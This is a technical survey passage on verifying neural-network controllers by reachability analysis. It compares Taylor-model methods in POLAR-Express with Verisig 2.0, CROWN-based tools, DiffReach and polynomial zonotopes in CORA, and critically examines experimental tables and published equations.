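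The wrapping effect was known long before either application. Liiva, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Taylor Model Based Validated Integration*, trace the field back to Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s. An early remedy used a coordinate system that moves with the solution, which makes the enclosure a parallelepiped (a slanted box) instead of an upright box. Over long times, the matrix that describes these coordinates can become numerically unstable. Lohner's method replaces it with a more stable one using a QR decomposition, a standard way to extract perpendicular axes from a matrix.

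For Taylor models, Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed preconditioning, which writes the solution as a composition of two Taylor models and lets the solver work on only one of them. Liiva and colleagues explain that something of this kind is necessary because the remainder in the basic method can never decrease from one time step to the next. With a symbolic remainder, the contribution of an old error shrinks whenever the accumulated matrix product does, so the remainder can decrease.

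*TERA* (2026), a framework for Taylor-model reachability, supports another remedy by Berz and Makino called shrink wrapping, which absorbs the remainder into a slightly enlarged polynomial part. Methods that change coordinates generally have to invert a square matrix. They cannot be applied directly to networks, because a layer that turns 12 inputs into 64 outputs has no inverse. Symbolic remainders require only matrix multiplication, which works for layers of any shape.

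### The quadrotor experiment

Huang and colleagues tested symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials separately on the quadrotor. The quadrotor's neural network sets three control inputs every 0.1 seconds, and the analysis covers 50 control steps. The three position coordinates and three velocities start within a given radius of zero, while the angles and their rates start at zero. The controller has to bring the altitude into $[0.94, 1.06]$.

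The plain version uses only Taylor polynomials and interval remainders. The other versions add symbolic remainders, the choice between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials, or both. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after the last step, in thousandths, with the running time in brackets. A dash means the tool could not compute all 50 steps.

| Radius | Order | Plain | Symbolic remainders | Bernstein | Both |
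|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 (229 s) | 0.13 (233 s) | 0.68 (228 s) | 0.12 (231 s) |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 (273 s) | 0.065 (251 s) | 0.50 (274 s) | 0.065 (251 s) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 (332 s) | 0.062 (270 s) | 0.47 (336 s) | 0.062 (270 s) |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 2.3 (319 s) | 10 (325 s) | 1.1 (289 s) |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 (352 s) | 0.22 (287 s) | 1.7 (349 s) | 0.22 (287 s) |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 (431 s) | 0.19 (304 s) | 1.5 (427 s) | 0.19 (304 s) |
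| 0.2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 (721 s) | 1.9 (412 s) | 7.8 (670 s) | 1.6 (394 s) |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 (761 s) | 0.92 (403 s) | 4.7 (728 s) | 0.81 (396 s) |
| 0.4 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 (1,271 s) |

Wherever the plain version finishes, adding symbolic remainders narrows the remainder by a factor of 4.7 to 8.4. The factor falls from about 8 at radius 0.1 to about 5 at radius 0.2. One would expect this decline, since symbolic remainders improve only the linear terms, and the nonlinear terms grow faster with the size of the set.

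Shrinking the remainder eightfold does not always change whether the proof succeeds. The target region for the altitude is 0.12 wide. At radius 0.1 and order 3, the plain remainder is 0.0018, or 1.5% of that width, so reducing it to 0.00022 is unlikely to affect the result. At radius 0.4, the remainder is 0.037, almost a third of the width, and only order 4 with both devices completes the run.

### How much the Bernstein polynomials contribute

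Huang and colleagues write that each technique significantly improves the result on its own. Their results only partly support this for Bernstein polynomials. Adding them narrows the remainder by 4% to 13% in the seven settings where the plain version finishes. When symbolic remainders are already used, adding Bernstein polynomials makes no visible difference in four of the eight comparable settings, and the gain is 8% to 16% in three others.

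Bernstein polynomials help more in the remaining settings. At radius 0.1 and order 2, they halve the remainder when symbolic remainders are used, and they allow a run without symbolic remainders to finish when it would otherwise fail. At radius 0.4 and order 4, the run finishes only if Bernstein polynomials are used together with symbolic remainders. In this experiment, Bernstein polynomials therefore mainly help runs that are close to failing, and they add little when a run is far from failing.

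POLAR evaluates $50 \times 3 \times 64 = 9{,}600$ hidden neurons in each run. The share for which the selection rule chose a Bernstein polynomial was always below 10%:

| Radius | Order | Without symbolic remainders | With symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 5.79% | 1.34% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.62% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3.57% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 9.68% | 4.80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.85% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6.70% | 0% |
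| 0.2 | 3 | 4.03% | 0.77% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.38% | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | 3.25% |

Symbolic remainders reduce the share of Bernstein polynomials in every setting. They keep the neurons' input ranges narrow, and Taylor polynomials have tighter error bounds on narrow ranges. This is also the explanation given by Huang and colleagues, who observe that, for a given radius, the rule chooses Bernstein polynomials more often when the remainders are larger. That holds at radii 0.05 and 0.1, but not at radius 0.2 without symbolic remainders, where order 3 has the larger remainder but the smaller share.

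At radius 0.2 and order 4, the share of 0.07% is about seven neuron evaluations out of 9,600, yet the final remainder is 12% narrower. This may be because an improvement at an early control step can carry through all the later ones, but the experiment does not record where in the run the seven evaluations occurred.

### Why tighter sets also save time

The version with both techniques is usually the fastest, even though each one adds computation. At radius 0.2 and order 4, it took 396 seconds, compared with 761 for the plain version. It was slower only at radius 0.05 and order 2, by two seconds.

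Huang and colleagues attribute the saving to the smaller part of the state space that the analysis explores. POLAR does not search the state space point by point, so the saving must arise in the computation of the Taylor models. One likely source is the plant solver. According to Liiva and colleagues, Flow\* computes the polynomial at each time step and then picks a trial remainder. It tests this remainder by inserting the Taylor model into the integral form of the differential equation. If the result does not fit inside the trial remainder, the solver tries a larger one. Once one fits, further rounds shrink it until the improvement becomes negligible. Wide sets can cause more trial remainders to fail and require more rounds of shrinking.

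The times at radius 0.1 fit this account. With symbolic remainders alone, order 2 took 319 seconds and order 3 took 287, although a polynomial in six variables has at most 28 terms at order 2 and 84 at order 3. The order-2 remainder was ten times as wide, and the extra work this caused evidently took more time than the shorter polynomials saved.

The solver probably accounts for only part of the slowdown on large initial sets. Huang and colleagues note that a larger set also requires more terms in each Taylor model, which slows the network computation. Wang and colleagues later timed the network and plant computations separately. At radius 0.4, a single-threaded run took 809 seconds for the network and 198 seconds for the plant.

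Some of the reported times should be read with caution. In four settings, the version with symbolic remainders alone and the version with both devices took the same number of seconds. The rule chose no Bernstein polynomials in those settings, but the program should still have computed them for comparison. Either computing them takes less than a second over 9,600 evaluations, or the program skips that step in some cases.

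The running time at radius 0.4 also differs, from 1,271 seconds in the preprint to 1,533 in the conference paper, where Huang and colleagues state that they used a different computer. All the other times in the two tables are identical, which would be very unlikely if they had rerun everything on the second computer. Comparisons of running time between the run with both devices at radius 0.4 and the runs at smaller radii are therefore uncertain by about 20%. The remainder widths are the same in both papers.

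## Joining the network to the plant over many control steps

Layer-by-layer propagation turns Taylor models of the plant's state into Taylor models of the control inputs. To cover many control steps, POLAR alternates this computation with Flow\*, which encloses the plant's motion until the network reads the state again.

### One control step

In the target problem with the initial box $[0.8, 0.9]\times[0.5, 0.6]$, the plant obeys

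$$x_1' = x_2, \qquad x_2' = u\,x_2^2 - x_1.$$

The analysis starts from the Taylor models $x_1 = 0.85 + 0.05a$ and $x_2 = 0.55 + 0.05b$, where $a$ and $b$ range over $[-1,1]$. Each control step then takes six operations:

1. Convert the Taylor models of the state into the network's inputs (preprocessing).
2. Propagate them through the network.
3. Convert the network's outputs into control inputs (postprocessing).
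4. Add each control input to the plant as an extra state variable with the equation $u' = 0$.
5. Compute flowpipes for the enlarged system up to the end of the control step.
6. Evaluate the last flowpipe at its end time and use the result as the state for the next control step.

This plant needs no preprocessing. One of its controllers ends in a tanh layer. In a short description of the tool, also titled *POLAR-Express*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) multiply the layer's output by 4 so that $u$ can range from $-4$ to 4.

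The equation $u' = 0$ keeps the control input constant between readings. The starting value of $u$ is the Taylor model from the network, which uses the same variables $a$ and $b$ as the state, so Flow\* can treat $u$ like any other state variable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network and the scaling give $u = -1 + 0.1a + 0.2b \pm 0.01$. At the start of the control step, the second plant equation becomes

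$$x_2' = -1.1525 - 0.01975a + 0.0055b + 0.0055ab + 0.0085b^2 + \dots \pm 0.0036,$$

where the dots stand for two very small cubic terms. The term in $b$ almost vanishes because a larger $x_2$ increases $x_2^2$ but also makes $u$ less negative. As a result, $x_2'$ lies in an interval about 0.08 wide. If the solver knew only that $u$ lies in $[-1.31, -0.69]$, these effects could not cancel, and the interval would be 0.40 wide.

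### From flowpipe to flowpipe

Flow\* divides the control step into shorter time steps and computes one flowpipe for each. Chen and colleagues explain the construction with the equation $x' = 1 + x^2$. They begin with the guess that the state stays at $x_0$ and insert it into the integral form

$$x(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t (1 + x(s)^2)\,ds.$$

At order 4, the first round gives $x_0 + t + x_0^2t$. The second adds $x_0t^2 + t^3/3$, and the third changes nothing, so the sum of these terms is the flowpipe's polynomial. Chen and colleagues then insert the whole Taylor model, with a trial remainder of $[-1, 1]$, into the integral. For $x_0$ in $[0, 0.5]$ and a time step of 0.2, the new remainder is $[-0.6, 0.82]$. It lies inside the trial interval, so the Taylor model encloses the solution.

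Replacing $t$ with the length of the time step gives a Taylor model that depends only on the initial-state variables, and the next flowpipe starts from it. In the two-variable problem, the polynomials are therefore still functions of $a$ and $b$ after 35 control steps.

The method loses some of the dependence between variables because it moves terms above order $k$ into the remainder and treats the remainders of $x$ and $u$ as unrelated intervals in the plant equation.

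### Preprocessing in the docking problem

The docking controller reads six quantities: $x/1000$, $y/1000$, $2v_x$, $2v_y$, the speed $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$ and the speed limit. Taylor-model arithmetic can handle the square root by Taylor expansion, but only around positive numbers, so the enclosure of $v_x^2+v_y^2$, which starts at 0.038, has to stay above zero. Postprocessing applies tanh to both network outputs, which keeps each thrust component between $-1$ and 1.

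Although the speed limit depends only on the position, Wang and colleagues model it as a fifth state variable $v_{\text{safe}}$, with its own differential equation and the initial interval $[0.2697, 0.2755]$. If this interval becomes a separate coordinate of the initial set, the analysis also covers starting states whose speed limit does not match their position. The proof remains valid, but these extra states are unnecessary. Initializing $v_{\text{safe}}$ with a Taylor model of $0.2 + 0.002054\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ in the position variables would exclude them.

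The printed equation for $v_{\text{safe}}$ also appears to be wrong. It divides $0.002054(xv_x + yv_y)$ by $v_{\text{safe}}$, but differentiating the definition gives $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ as the denominator. At the start, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.27 and $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ is about 35, so the printed equation would change the speed limit about 130 times too fast.

### Switching rules and domain contraction

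Some controllers apply different formulas in different regions, for example to clip a control input at its limit. POLAR-Express accepts such rules before and after the network as guarded transitions, which have the form

$$\gamma(x) \rightarrow x' = \Pi(x).$$

The guard $\gamma$ is a list of inequalities. When all of them hold, $\Pi$ gives the new value $x'$ (the prime does not mean a derivative here). No two guards may overlap. The formulas may contain polynomials, sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots, which is enough to express a lookup table.

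To apply a rule, POLAR-Express has to restrict the current Taylor model to the states that satisfy the guard, but the restricted set is usually not a Taylor model. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced domain contraction, which keeps the polynomials and shrinks the box over which their variables range by removing parts that cannot lead to a state satisfying the guard.

For example, let a controller use one rule when $s \le 0$ and another when $s > 0$, and let the current enclosure be

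$$s = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.1b \pm 0.05.$$

For a given $a$, the smallest possible $s$ is $0.05 + 0.5a$, which occurs at $b = -1$ with an error of $-0.05$, so the first rule can apply only if $a \le -0.1$. The largest possible $s$ is $0.35 + 0.5a$, so the second rule requires $a > -0.7$. The analysis continues with $a$ in $[-1, -0.1]$ for the first rule and in $[-0.7, 1]$ for the second.

Both branches include the values of $a$ between $-0.7$ and $-0.1$, an overlap of 0.6. The error of $\pm 0.05$ causes 0.2 of this overlap. The other 0.4 arises because a box cannot follow the boundary $s = 0$, which runs diagonally through the square of possible values of $a$ and $b$.

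The tool paper *Flow* combines domain contraction with a second technique, which converts the Taylor model into a polyhedron or zonotope, intersects it with the guard and converts the result back. The second technique can be more accurate, but the new Taylor model describes the shape of the intersection and may no longer show how each state depends on its initial state. For POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues mention only domain contraction.

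In one of Wang and colleagues' test problems, a neural network steers a quadrotor that has to follow a moving planned position. The network is a bang-bang controller that classifies each state into one of a few fixed actions, each of which sets the pitch, roll and thrust. Wang and colleagues do not give the guards, but a natural guard for an action is that it has the highest score among the network's outputs.

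Within a branch, the control input is a constant and has no remainder. The main risk is that the number of branches grows too large. If the reachable set crossed a switching boundary in each of the 30 control steps, and each crossing split every branch in two, there would be about a billion branches. POLAR-Express took 13.1 seconds to prove that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 of the planned position along each axis, so it must have followed far fewer. The initial set is small: two of the relative position coordinates each span a width of 0.025, and the remaining coordinate and the velocities are fixed.

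The planned velocity also changes abruptly after 2, 4 and 5 seconds. Each change comes at the end of a control step, so the solver can just switch to a new plant equation.

### Plants that move in discrete steps

A discrete-time plant has an update formula in place of a differential equation. In the Mountain Car problem, a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. In each step, the position changes by the velocity, and the velocity $v$ changes according to

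$$v_{\text{new}} = v + 0.0015u - 0.0025\cos(3p),$$

where $p$ is the position. POLAR substitutes the Taylor models of $p$, $v$ and $u$ into the formulas and bounds the error of the cosine's expansion. No integration is necessary, and there are no states between the steps to enclose.

The car starts at rest with $p$ in $[-0.53, -0.5]$, so the polynomials have only one variable. The plant computation took 0.14 seconds for 150 steps on one thread, which is less than a millisecond per step. It took about a quarter of a second per step in the docking problem, which requires solving a differential equation with more variables.

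### The soundness theorem

Let $(p, I)$ be the $i$-th flowpipe in control step $j$, with control steps counted from zero, and let $\delta$ be the length of a flowpipe. The soundness theorem for both tools states that

$$\varphi(c,\ j\delta_c + (i-1)\delta + \tau) \in p(c, \tau) + I$$

for every initial state $c$ in $X_0$ and every time $\tau$ in $[0, \delta]$. The left side is the true state of the trajectory from $c$.

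The theorem holds for each initial state separately. Substituting a particular $c$ gives a polynomial in time which, together with $I$, encloses the corresponding trajectory. The enclosure also covers the time between the network's readings, when a collision could otherwise go unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues prove the theorem by induction. At time zero, the Taylor model of the state is exact. Suppose that at the start of control step $j$, it contains the true state for every $c$. Preprocessing, the network and postprocessing all preserve enclosures, so the resulting Taylor model contains the control input that the real controller would compute for each $c$. The true state and control input therefore lie in the sets from which the first flowpipe starts, and the solver guarantees that this flowpipe contains the trajectory until the flowpipe ends. The same argument applies to each later flowpipe.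 The last one contains the true state at the end of the control step, as step $j+1$ requires.

With switching rules, a trajectory that starts from $c$ satisfies one of the guards. In each branch, domain contraction removes only initial states that cannot satisfy that branch's guard, so $c$ remains in the branch whose guard its trajectory satisfies.

The theorem is about the mathematical model. It assumes an accurate plant equation and no sensor noise, outside disturbance or delay in applying the control input.

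### Floating-point rounding

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its results. The program's answer counts as a proof only if the remainders include the rounding errors. In a different program, the Taylor model toolbox from the technical university in Hamburg (TUHH), the error interval includes both rounding and truncation errors, according to *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox*.

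It is not clear that POLAR does the same. The POLAR, POLAR-Express and Flow\* tool papers do not discuss rounding. POLAR takes its Taylor-model arithmetic from Flow\*, whose installation requires MPFR, a library that can round each result up or down. Flow\* could therefore round the ends of intervals outwards, but the dependency alone does not prove that it accounts for every rounding error.

Yang and colleagues' example code for the two-variable problem declares the plant as `ODE<Real>`, a type name that suggests the coefficients are single numbers rather than intervals. If so, the program would need to bound the coefficients' rounding errors separately, and the papers describe no such step.

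In practice, rounding is unlikely to change many results. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, while even the narrowest altitude remainder in the quadrotor experiment was $0.00006$ wide. But a formal proof has to account for small errors too, especially over a long computation.

### What multithreading saves

POLAR-Express distributes the neurons of each layer over several processor threads. The layers still have to follow one another, and the plant computation does not use this form of parallelism. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a six-core computer:

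| Problem and controller | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable target problem, ReLU, 2 × 20 | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |
| Same plant, tanh, 2 × 20 | 2.6 s | 1.44 s | 0.14–0.18 s |
| Attitude control, sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 10.1 s | 8.0 s | 0.5–0.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh, 2 × 64 | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 30 s |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 809 s | 317 s | 198–213 s |

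Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the amount of work per neuron. Over 35 control steps, the small ReLU network requires 1,435 neuron evaluations, which take about 0.06 milliseconds each on one thread. Managing the threads adds about 0.3 milliseconds per neuron, far more than the calculation itself. A neuron in the quadrotor controller takes about 83 milliseconds, so the overhead hardly matters.

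Even there, 12 threads make the network computation only 2.6 times as fast. If six cores made the parallel part exactly six times as fast, this would mean that about 27% of the original work still ran on one thread. The total time, including the plant computation, falls from 1,007 to 529 seconds. The plant computation then takes 40% of the total, so about 200 seconds would remain even if the network computation took no time.

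For docking, the total falls by only 18%. Faster network propagation would help little in that problem unless the plant solver also became faster.

### Network size and the size of the initial set

Huang and colleagues varied the controller's depth from 2 to 5 layers and its width from 64 to 200 neurons, and found that the running time grew only mildly. A larger network requires more polynomials, but none of them has more variables. Widening two neighbouring layers from 64 to 200 neurons roughly triples the number of neurons and multiplies the number of weights between the layers by about ten. The plant computation stays the same size because the number of control inputs does not change.

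A larger initial set makes every polynomial approximation less accurate. With the variables rescaled to $[-1,1]$, doubling the initial set's radius multiplies a term of degree $d$ by $2^d$. Truncation at order 4 removes terms of degree 5 and higher, and the degree-5 terms become 32 times as large. The bounds on the removed terms widen the remainder, which widens the neurons' input ranges in the next control step and increases the approximation errors there.

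The quadrotor experiment shows how suddenly this can become a problem. With both symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials at order 4, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 widened the altitude remainder by a factor of 3.1. Doubling it again to 0.2 widened the remainder by a further factor of 4.3, and doubling it to 0.4 by a further factor of 46. The running time rose by less than a third at each of the first two doublings and more than tripled at the last.

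Splitting the initial set can reverse this growth in the remainder, but it takes many runs. Six of the quadrotor's coordinates vary in the initial set, so halving the box along each of them produces 64 smaller boxes. A run at radius 0.2 takes 396 seconds, so running all 64 in sequence would take about seven hours, 20 times as long as the single run at radius 0.4. Splitting makes sense when the single run fails or its result is too loose, or when there are enough computers to process the boxes in parallel.

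Splitting only the coordinates that cause the most error takes less computation than splitting all of them. Halving the range of one coordinate requires two runs, which saves time if each takes less than half as long as the original. POLAR's developers split the coordinates unevenly in this way for the cart in the 2022 competition.

The Flow\* tool paper illustrates how the number of variables affects the choice by comparing Flow\* with VNODE-LP, a solver that encloses the state in boxes. VNODE-LP often fails on large initial sets, so the paper splits the sets for VNODE-LP but not for Flow\*. On a two-variable system, VNODE-LP took 1.9 seconds and Flow\* took 8.2. On a nine-variable system, VNODE-LP took 318 seconds and Flow\* took 121. The solvers differ in other ways too, but the results fit Chen and colleagues' observation that the number of pieces often grows exponentially with the number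 of state variables.

Wang and colleagues identify the number of state variables, the length of the control step, and the number of control steps as the main limits on scaling. Long steps and many steps both make it harder to preserve the dependence on the initial state.

A robot that repeats the analysis while it moves can analyze a short time span each time. Yang and colleagues describe a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, that uses POLAR-Express to compute its reachable set over the next 30 steps. If the reachable set touches an obstacle, a backup controller takes over until the neural network's predicted path is clear. Each new analysis can start from the latest measurement, so errors from earlier predictions do not accumulate. But each analysis covers only the next 30 steps, so this method cannot prove before the robot sets out that its whole journey will be safe.

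## Other ways of tracking dependence through a neural controller

POLAR's network analysis takes and returns polynomials in the initial state. Other tools pass different objects between the network and the plant, and the rest of the analysis cannot recover any dependence they drop in the exchange.

The earliest alternatives fit one polynomial to the whole network. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) extend the tool Sherlock to fit a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs by regression, then bound its error with an optimisation solver. ReachNN, by Huang and colleagues, uses a Bernstein polynomial and bounds its error by sampling, a method POLAR later adopted for single neurons. Both tools return a function enclosure. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues judge that such methods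 work for several state variables but cannot sample densely enough for more. This criticism applies most clearly to ReachNN, whose error bound depends on the samples. Sherlock's error bound does not depend on them, and Dutta and colleagues tested the tool on systems with up to 17 state variables.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 (2021) is the method most similar to POLAR. It also passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and uses Flow\* for the plant, but it controls the remainders differently.

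After applying a layer's weights and biases, Verisig 2.0 has a Taylor model $c + Mx_0 + N(x_0) + I$ for the neurons' inputs. Here $c$ is the constant part, $M$ contains the linear coefficients, $N$ contains the higher-order terms and $I$ is the remainder. Preconditioning factors $M$ into $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and rewrites the model as

$$c + Qy, \qquad y = Rx_0 + Q^{\top}N(x_0) + Q^{\top}I.$$

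The tool computes the activation polynomials in terms of $y$ and then substitutes the expression for $y$. This is meant to reduce the wrapping effect by aligning the coordinates with the set. The linear part determines the rotation because it usually dominates once the variables range over $[-1,1]$. A layer's weight matrix often has no inverse, but the method doesn't need one because it uses $Q$, a square matrix whose inverse is its transpose.

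Unlike POLAR's symbolic remainders, rotation does not protect the interval remainder from widening. If $I$ is a square and $Q$ rotates by 45 degrees, boxing $Q^{\top}I$ and then multiplying the box by $Q$ doubles the width of the remainder, even though the two rotations cancel.

When a remainder becomes too large despite preconditioning, Verisig 2.0 uses shrink wrapping to absorb it into the polynomial part. In the experiments, it did so when the remainder exceeded both $10^{-6}$ and 1% of the Taylor model's total range.

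Shrink wrapping usually tries to preserve the shape of the set. Ivanov and colleagues chose a simpler version, which encloses the whole set in a box and gives each coordinate a new variable. They report that this caused no loss of precision in their initial experiments, but it discards all dependence between the coordinates. Suppose two state variables both equal $0.1a \pm 0.002$, with $a$ in $[-1,1]$. Their difference is at most 0.004 in magnitude. The remainder makes up about 2% of the range, so shrink wrapping applies, and the variables become $0.102y_1$ and $0.102y_2$. Their difference can now be as large as 0.204. The new polynomials also depend on the state at the moment of conversion instead of the initial state. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that converting too often can add error by removing useful information.

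Verisig 2.0 approximates each activation with a Taylor polynomial, so it needs differentiable activations and can't handle ReLU. Only this step imposes the restriction, since preconditioning and shrink wrapping would work equally well with a Bernstein polynomial.

### Linear bounds in place of polynomials

CROWN, a method developed for verifying networks in isolation, bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. The calculation works backwards from the output and replaces each activation function with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the coefficient multiplying it.

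The controller $u = \max(0,-x) - \max(0,x)$ from the one-variable loop shows how this works. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, each ReLU lies between the lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$, where $z$ is the neuron's input. An upper bound on $u$ requires the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, because the second has a minus sign:

$$u \le \left(-\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac{x}{2} = -x + \tfrac12.$$

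Swapping the lines gives the lower bound $-x - \tfrac12$, so $u = -x \pm 0.5$ and the next state is $0.5x \pm 0.25$. This lies in $[-0.75, 0.75]$, compared with $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for interval coupling and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for the true set.

In a deeper network, the calculation substitutes each layer's weights and then moves back to the previous layer. It needs an input range for every neuron. Running the same backward calculation with that neuron as the output gives the tightest range.

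CROWN-Reach joins these bounds to a plant solver. Its developers describe it in a report on the 2026 verification competition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Flow\* computes Taylor models for the plant, and CROWN-Reach combines them symbolically with the linear bounds on the network. If the state is $x = 0.5a + 0.1a^2$ and the network satisfies $u = -x \pm 0.05$, substitution gives

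$$u = -0.5a - 0.1a^2 \pm 0.05.$$

The quadratic term from the plant remains, even though the description of the network is linear. Any curvature in the network becomes part of the error.

Shen and Chou write that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically connect the network and plant computations through intervals only. This is wrong for POLAR, whose published algorithm passes Taylor models in both directions, and it contradicts the account that CROWN-Reach's developers give in the competition report. The developers have not yet published a full description of CROWN-Reach, so their account is the better guide for now.

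Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, uses linear Taylor models for both the plant and the network. Its network step, CROWN-TM, relies on a linear Taylor model being equivalent to two parallel linear bounds. For a ReLU neuron whose input range $[l,u]$ crosses zero, the upper line has slope $u/(u-l)$, while the lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1. CROWN-TM requires the final bounds to share a slope, and using parallel lines at every neuron ensures this. Doing so gives up the freedom to choose the lower slopes, which α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, optimises to tighten its bounds.

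Standard CROWN also takes a box of inputs. CROWN-TM instead writes the state as $c + Az + r$, where $z$ contains the variables of the Taylor model and $r$ is the unknown error in its remainder, and treats $z$ and $r$ as the network's inputs. Suppose the state variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $a$, which lies in $[-1,1]$, and a neuron's input is $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$. Over the box $[-1,1]^2$, this input ranges from $-1.5$ to $2.5$ and crosses zero. In terms of $a$, it is exactly 0.5, so the neuron is always active and needs no approximation.

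CROWN-TM keeps linear coefficients for the error $r$ through the whole network and evaluates them as an interval only at the output. Symbolic remainders in POLAR have much the same effect. Both tools lose the connection between the control input's error and the state's error at the output.

Linear bounds are calculated mostly with matrix operations, which suit graphics processors, and Li and colleagues report processing tens of thousands of subdomains at once. The same software handles large networks and many architectures, including convolutional layers, residual connections and softmax.

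The bounds are also differentiable, so they can guide training. Shen and Chou add the term $\lambda\log(1+V)$ to the training loss, where $V$ is the total width of the computed reachable sets and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. They start with short time spans and large initial sets, then lengthen the spans and shrink the sets. In their tests on a quadrotor and a robot pushing a T-shaped object, these models had much tighter reachable sets than normally trained ones and were only slightly less accurate.

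DiffReach mainly loses curvature, because it has no terms such as $a^2$ or $ab$ in the state variables and the remainder has to cover them. It converts even its optional products of a variable with time into intervals before they enter the network.

### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* defines one as the set of all points

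$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1].$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $h_j$ are called generators, and the whole numbers $E_{ki}$ are exponents. Each dependent factor $\alpha_k$ may occur in several terms, while each independent factor $\beta_j$ occurs in only one.

A Taylor model whose variables range over $[-1,1]$ can be written directly in this form. Its variables become the $\alpha_k$, and its remainder becomes a set of generators $h_j$ that each point along one axis. Polynomial zonotopes are more general because an $h_j$ can point in any direction. Applying a linear map rotates and stretches the generators, and the result doesn't need to be enclosed in a new box, which preserves the linear dependence between errors.

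The network analysis proceeds layer by layer, as in POLAR. It approximates each activation with a quadratic, applies the quadratic to the set and adds an interval for the approximation error. Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope produces another polynomial zonotope, so the method doesn't have to drop terms above a fixed order. But the degree can double at each layer, reaching 8 after three layers. To keep the representation manageable, CORA can reduce the number of generators after each layer, which replaces some of the dependence with a simpler enclosure.

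For a ReLU neuron whose range $[l,u]$ crosses zero, one of CORA's quadratics is

$$g(z) = \frac{u\,(z-l)^2}{(u-l)^2}.$$

This is the same as POLAR-Express's order-2 Bernstein polynomial when the midpoint of the range is at or below zero. The two differ if most of the range is positive. On $[-0.1, 1]$, CORA's formula is off by as much as 0.20, and centring the error leaves about $\pm 0.105$, compared with $\pm 0.041$ for the Bernstein enclosure. CORA can also fit a quadratic by regression or use a linear approximation. It can run several methods and keep the one with the smallest approximation error, whereas POLAR-Express compares its candidates for smooth activations only after composition.

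Xie and Alanwar use their Chebyshev polynomials inside the same polynomial zonotopes. The change matters most for sigmoids that act as switches between control modes. Such a switch can be written as a sigmoid of $z/\tau$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes it sharper. Its Taylor series centred at $m$ has a radius of convergence of $\sqrt{m^2 + \pi^2\tau^2}$, which is only 0.31 at the switching point ($m = 0$) when $\tau = 0.1$.

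In Xie and Alanwar's measurements, the width that Chebyshev polynomials could handle exceeded this Taylor limit from about degree 20. POLAR's experiments use far lower orders, so this result has little bearing on typical settings. At low orders, the benefit of Chebyshev polynomials is a smaller approximation error on a given range. Xie and Alanwar's proofs also concern a discrete-time plant. A continuous-time plant would require a bound on the discretisation error and an enclosure of the states between steps, both of which Flow\* already provides for POLAR.

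### Range and function enclosures as a matter of degree

Wang and colleagues divide tools into two groups. They place POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 among those that compute function enclosures, and CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, RINO and their own combination of α,β-CROWN with Flow\* among those that compute only ranges. The exchanged objects suggest a less clear-cut picture:

| Design | Enters the network analysis | Leaves it | Dependence that survives |
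|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Box of states | Intervals | None between state and control input |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | Taylor models | Polynomial, until shrink wrapping |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | Taylor models | Polynomial in the initial state, up to order $k$ |
| CROWN-Reach | State set from Flow\* | Linear bounds | Linear through the network, polynomial through the plant |
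| DiffReach | Linear Taylor models | Linear Taylor models | Linear |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial in shared factors, until reduction |

Dutta and colleagues tested two ways of coupling the network to Flow\* on a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, with an initial box only 0.01 wide in each direction. When they passed only the network's output range, the error became too large after two control steps. With a fitted polynomial, the analysis covered 20 steps and could have continued.

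The baseline built from α,β-CROWN represents linear bounds less fairly. α,β-CROWN computes linear functions of the network's input, and Wang and colleagues note that such methods track dependence between input and output. But their baseline reduced these functions to intervals before passing them to Flow\*. Its large overapproximations are therefore evidence against passing intervals to the plant solver, but they do not show how linear bounds perform when the solver receives them intact, as in CROWN-Reach.

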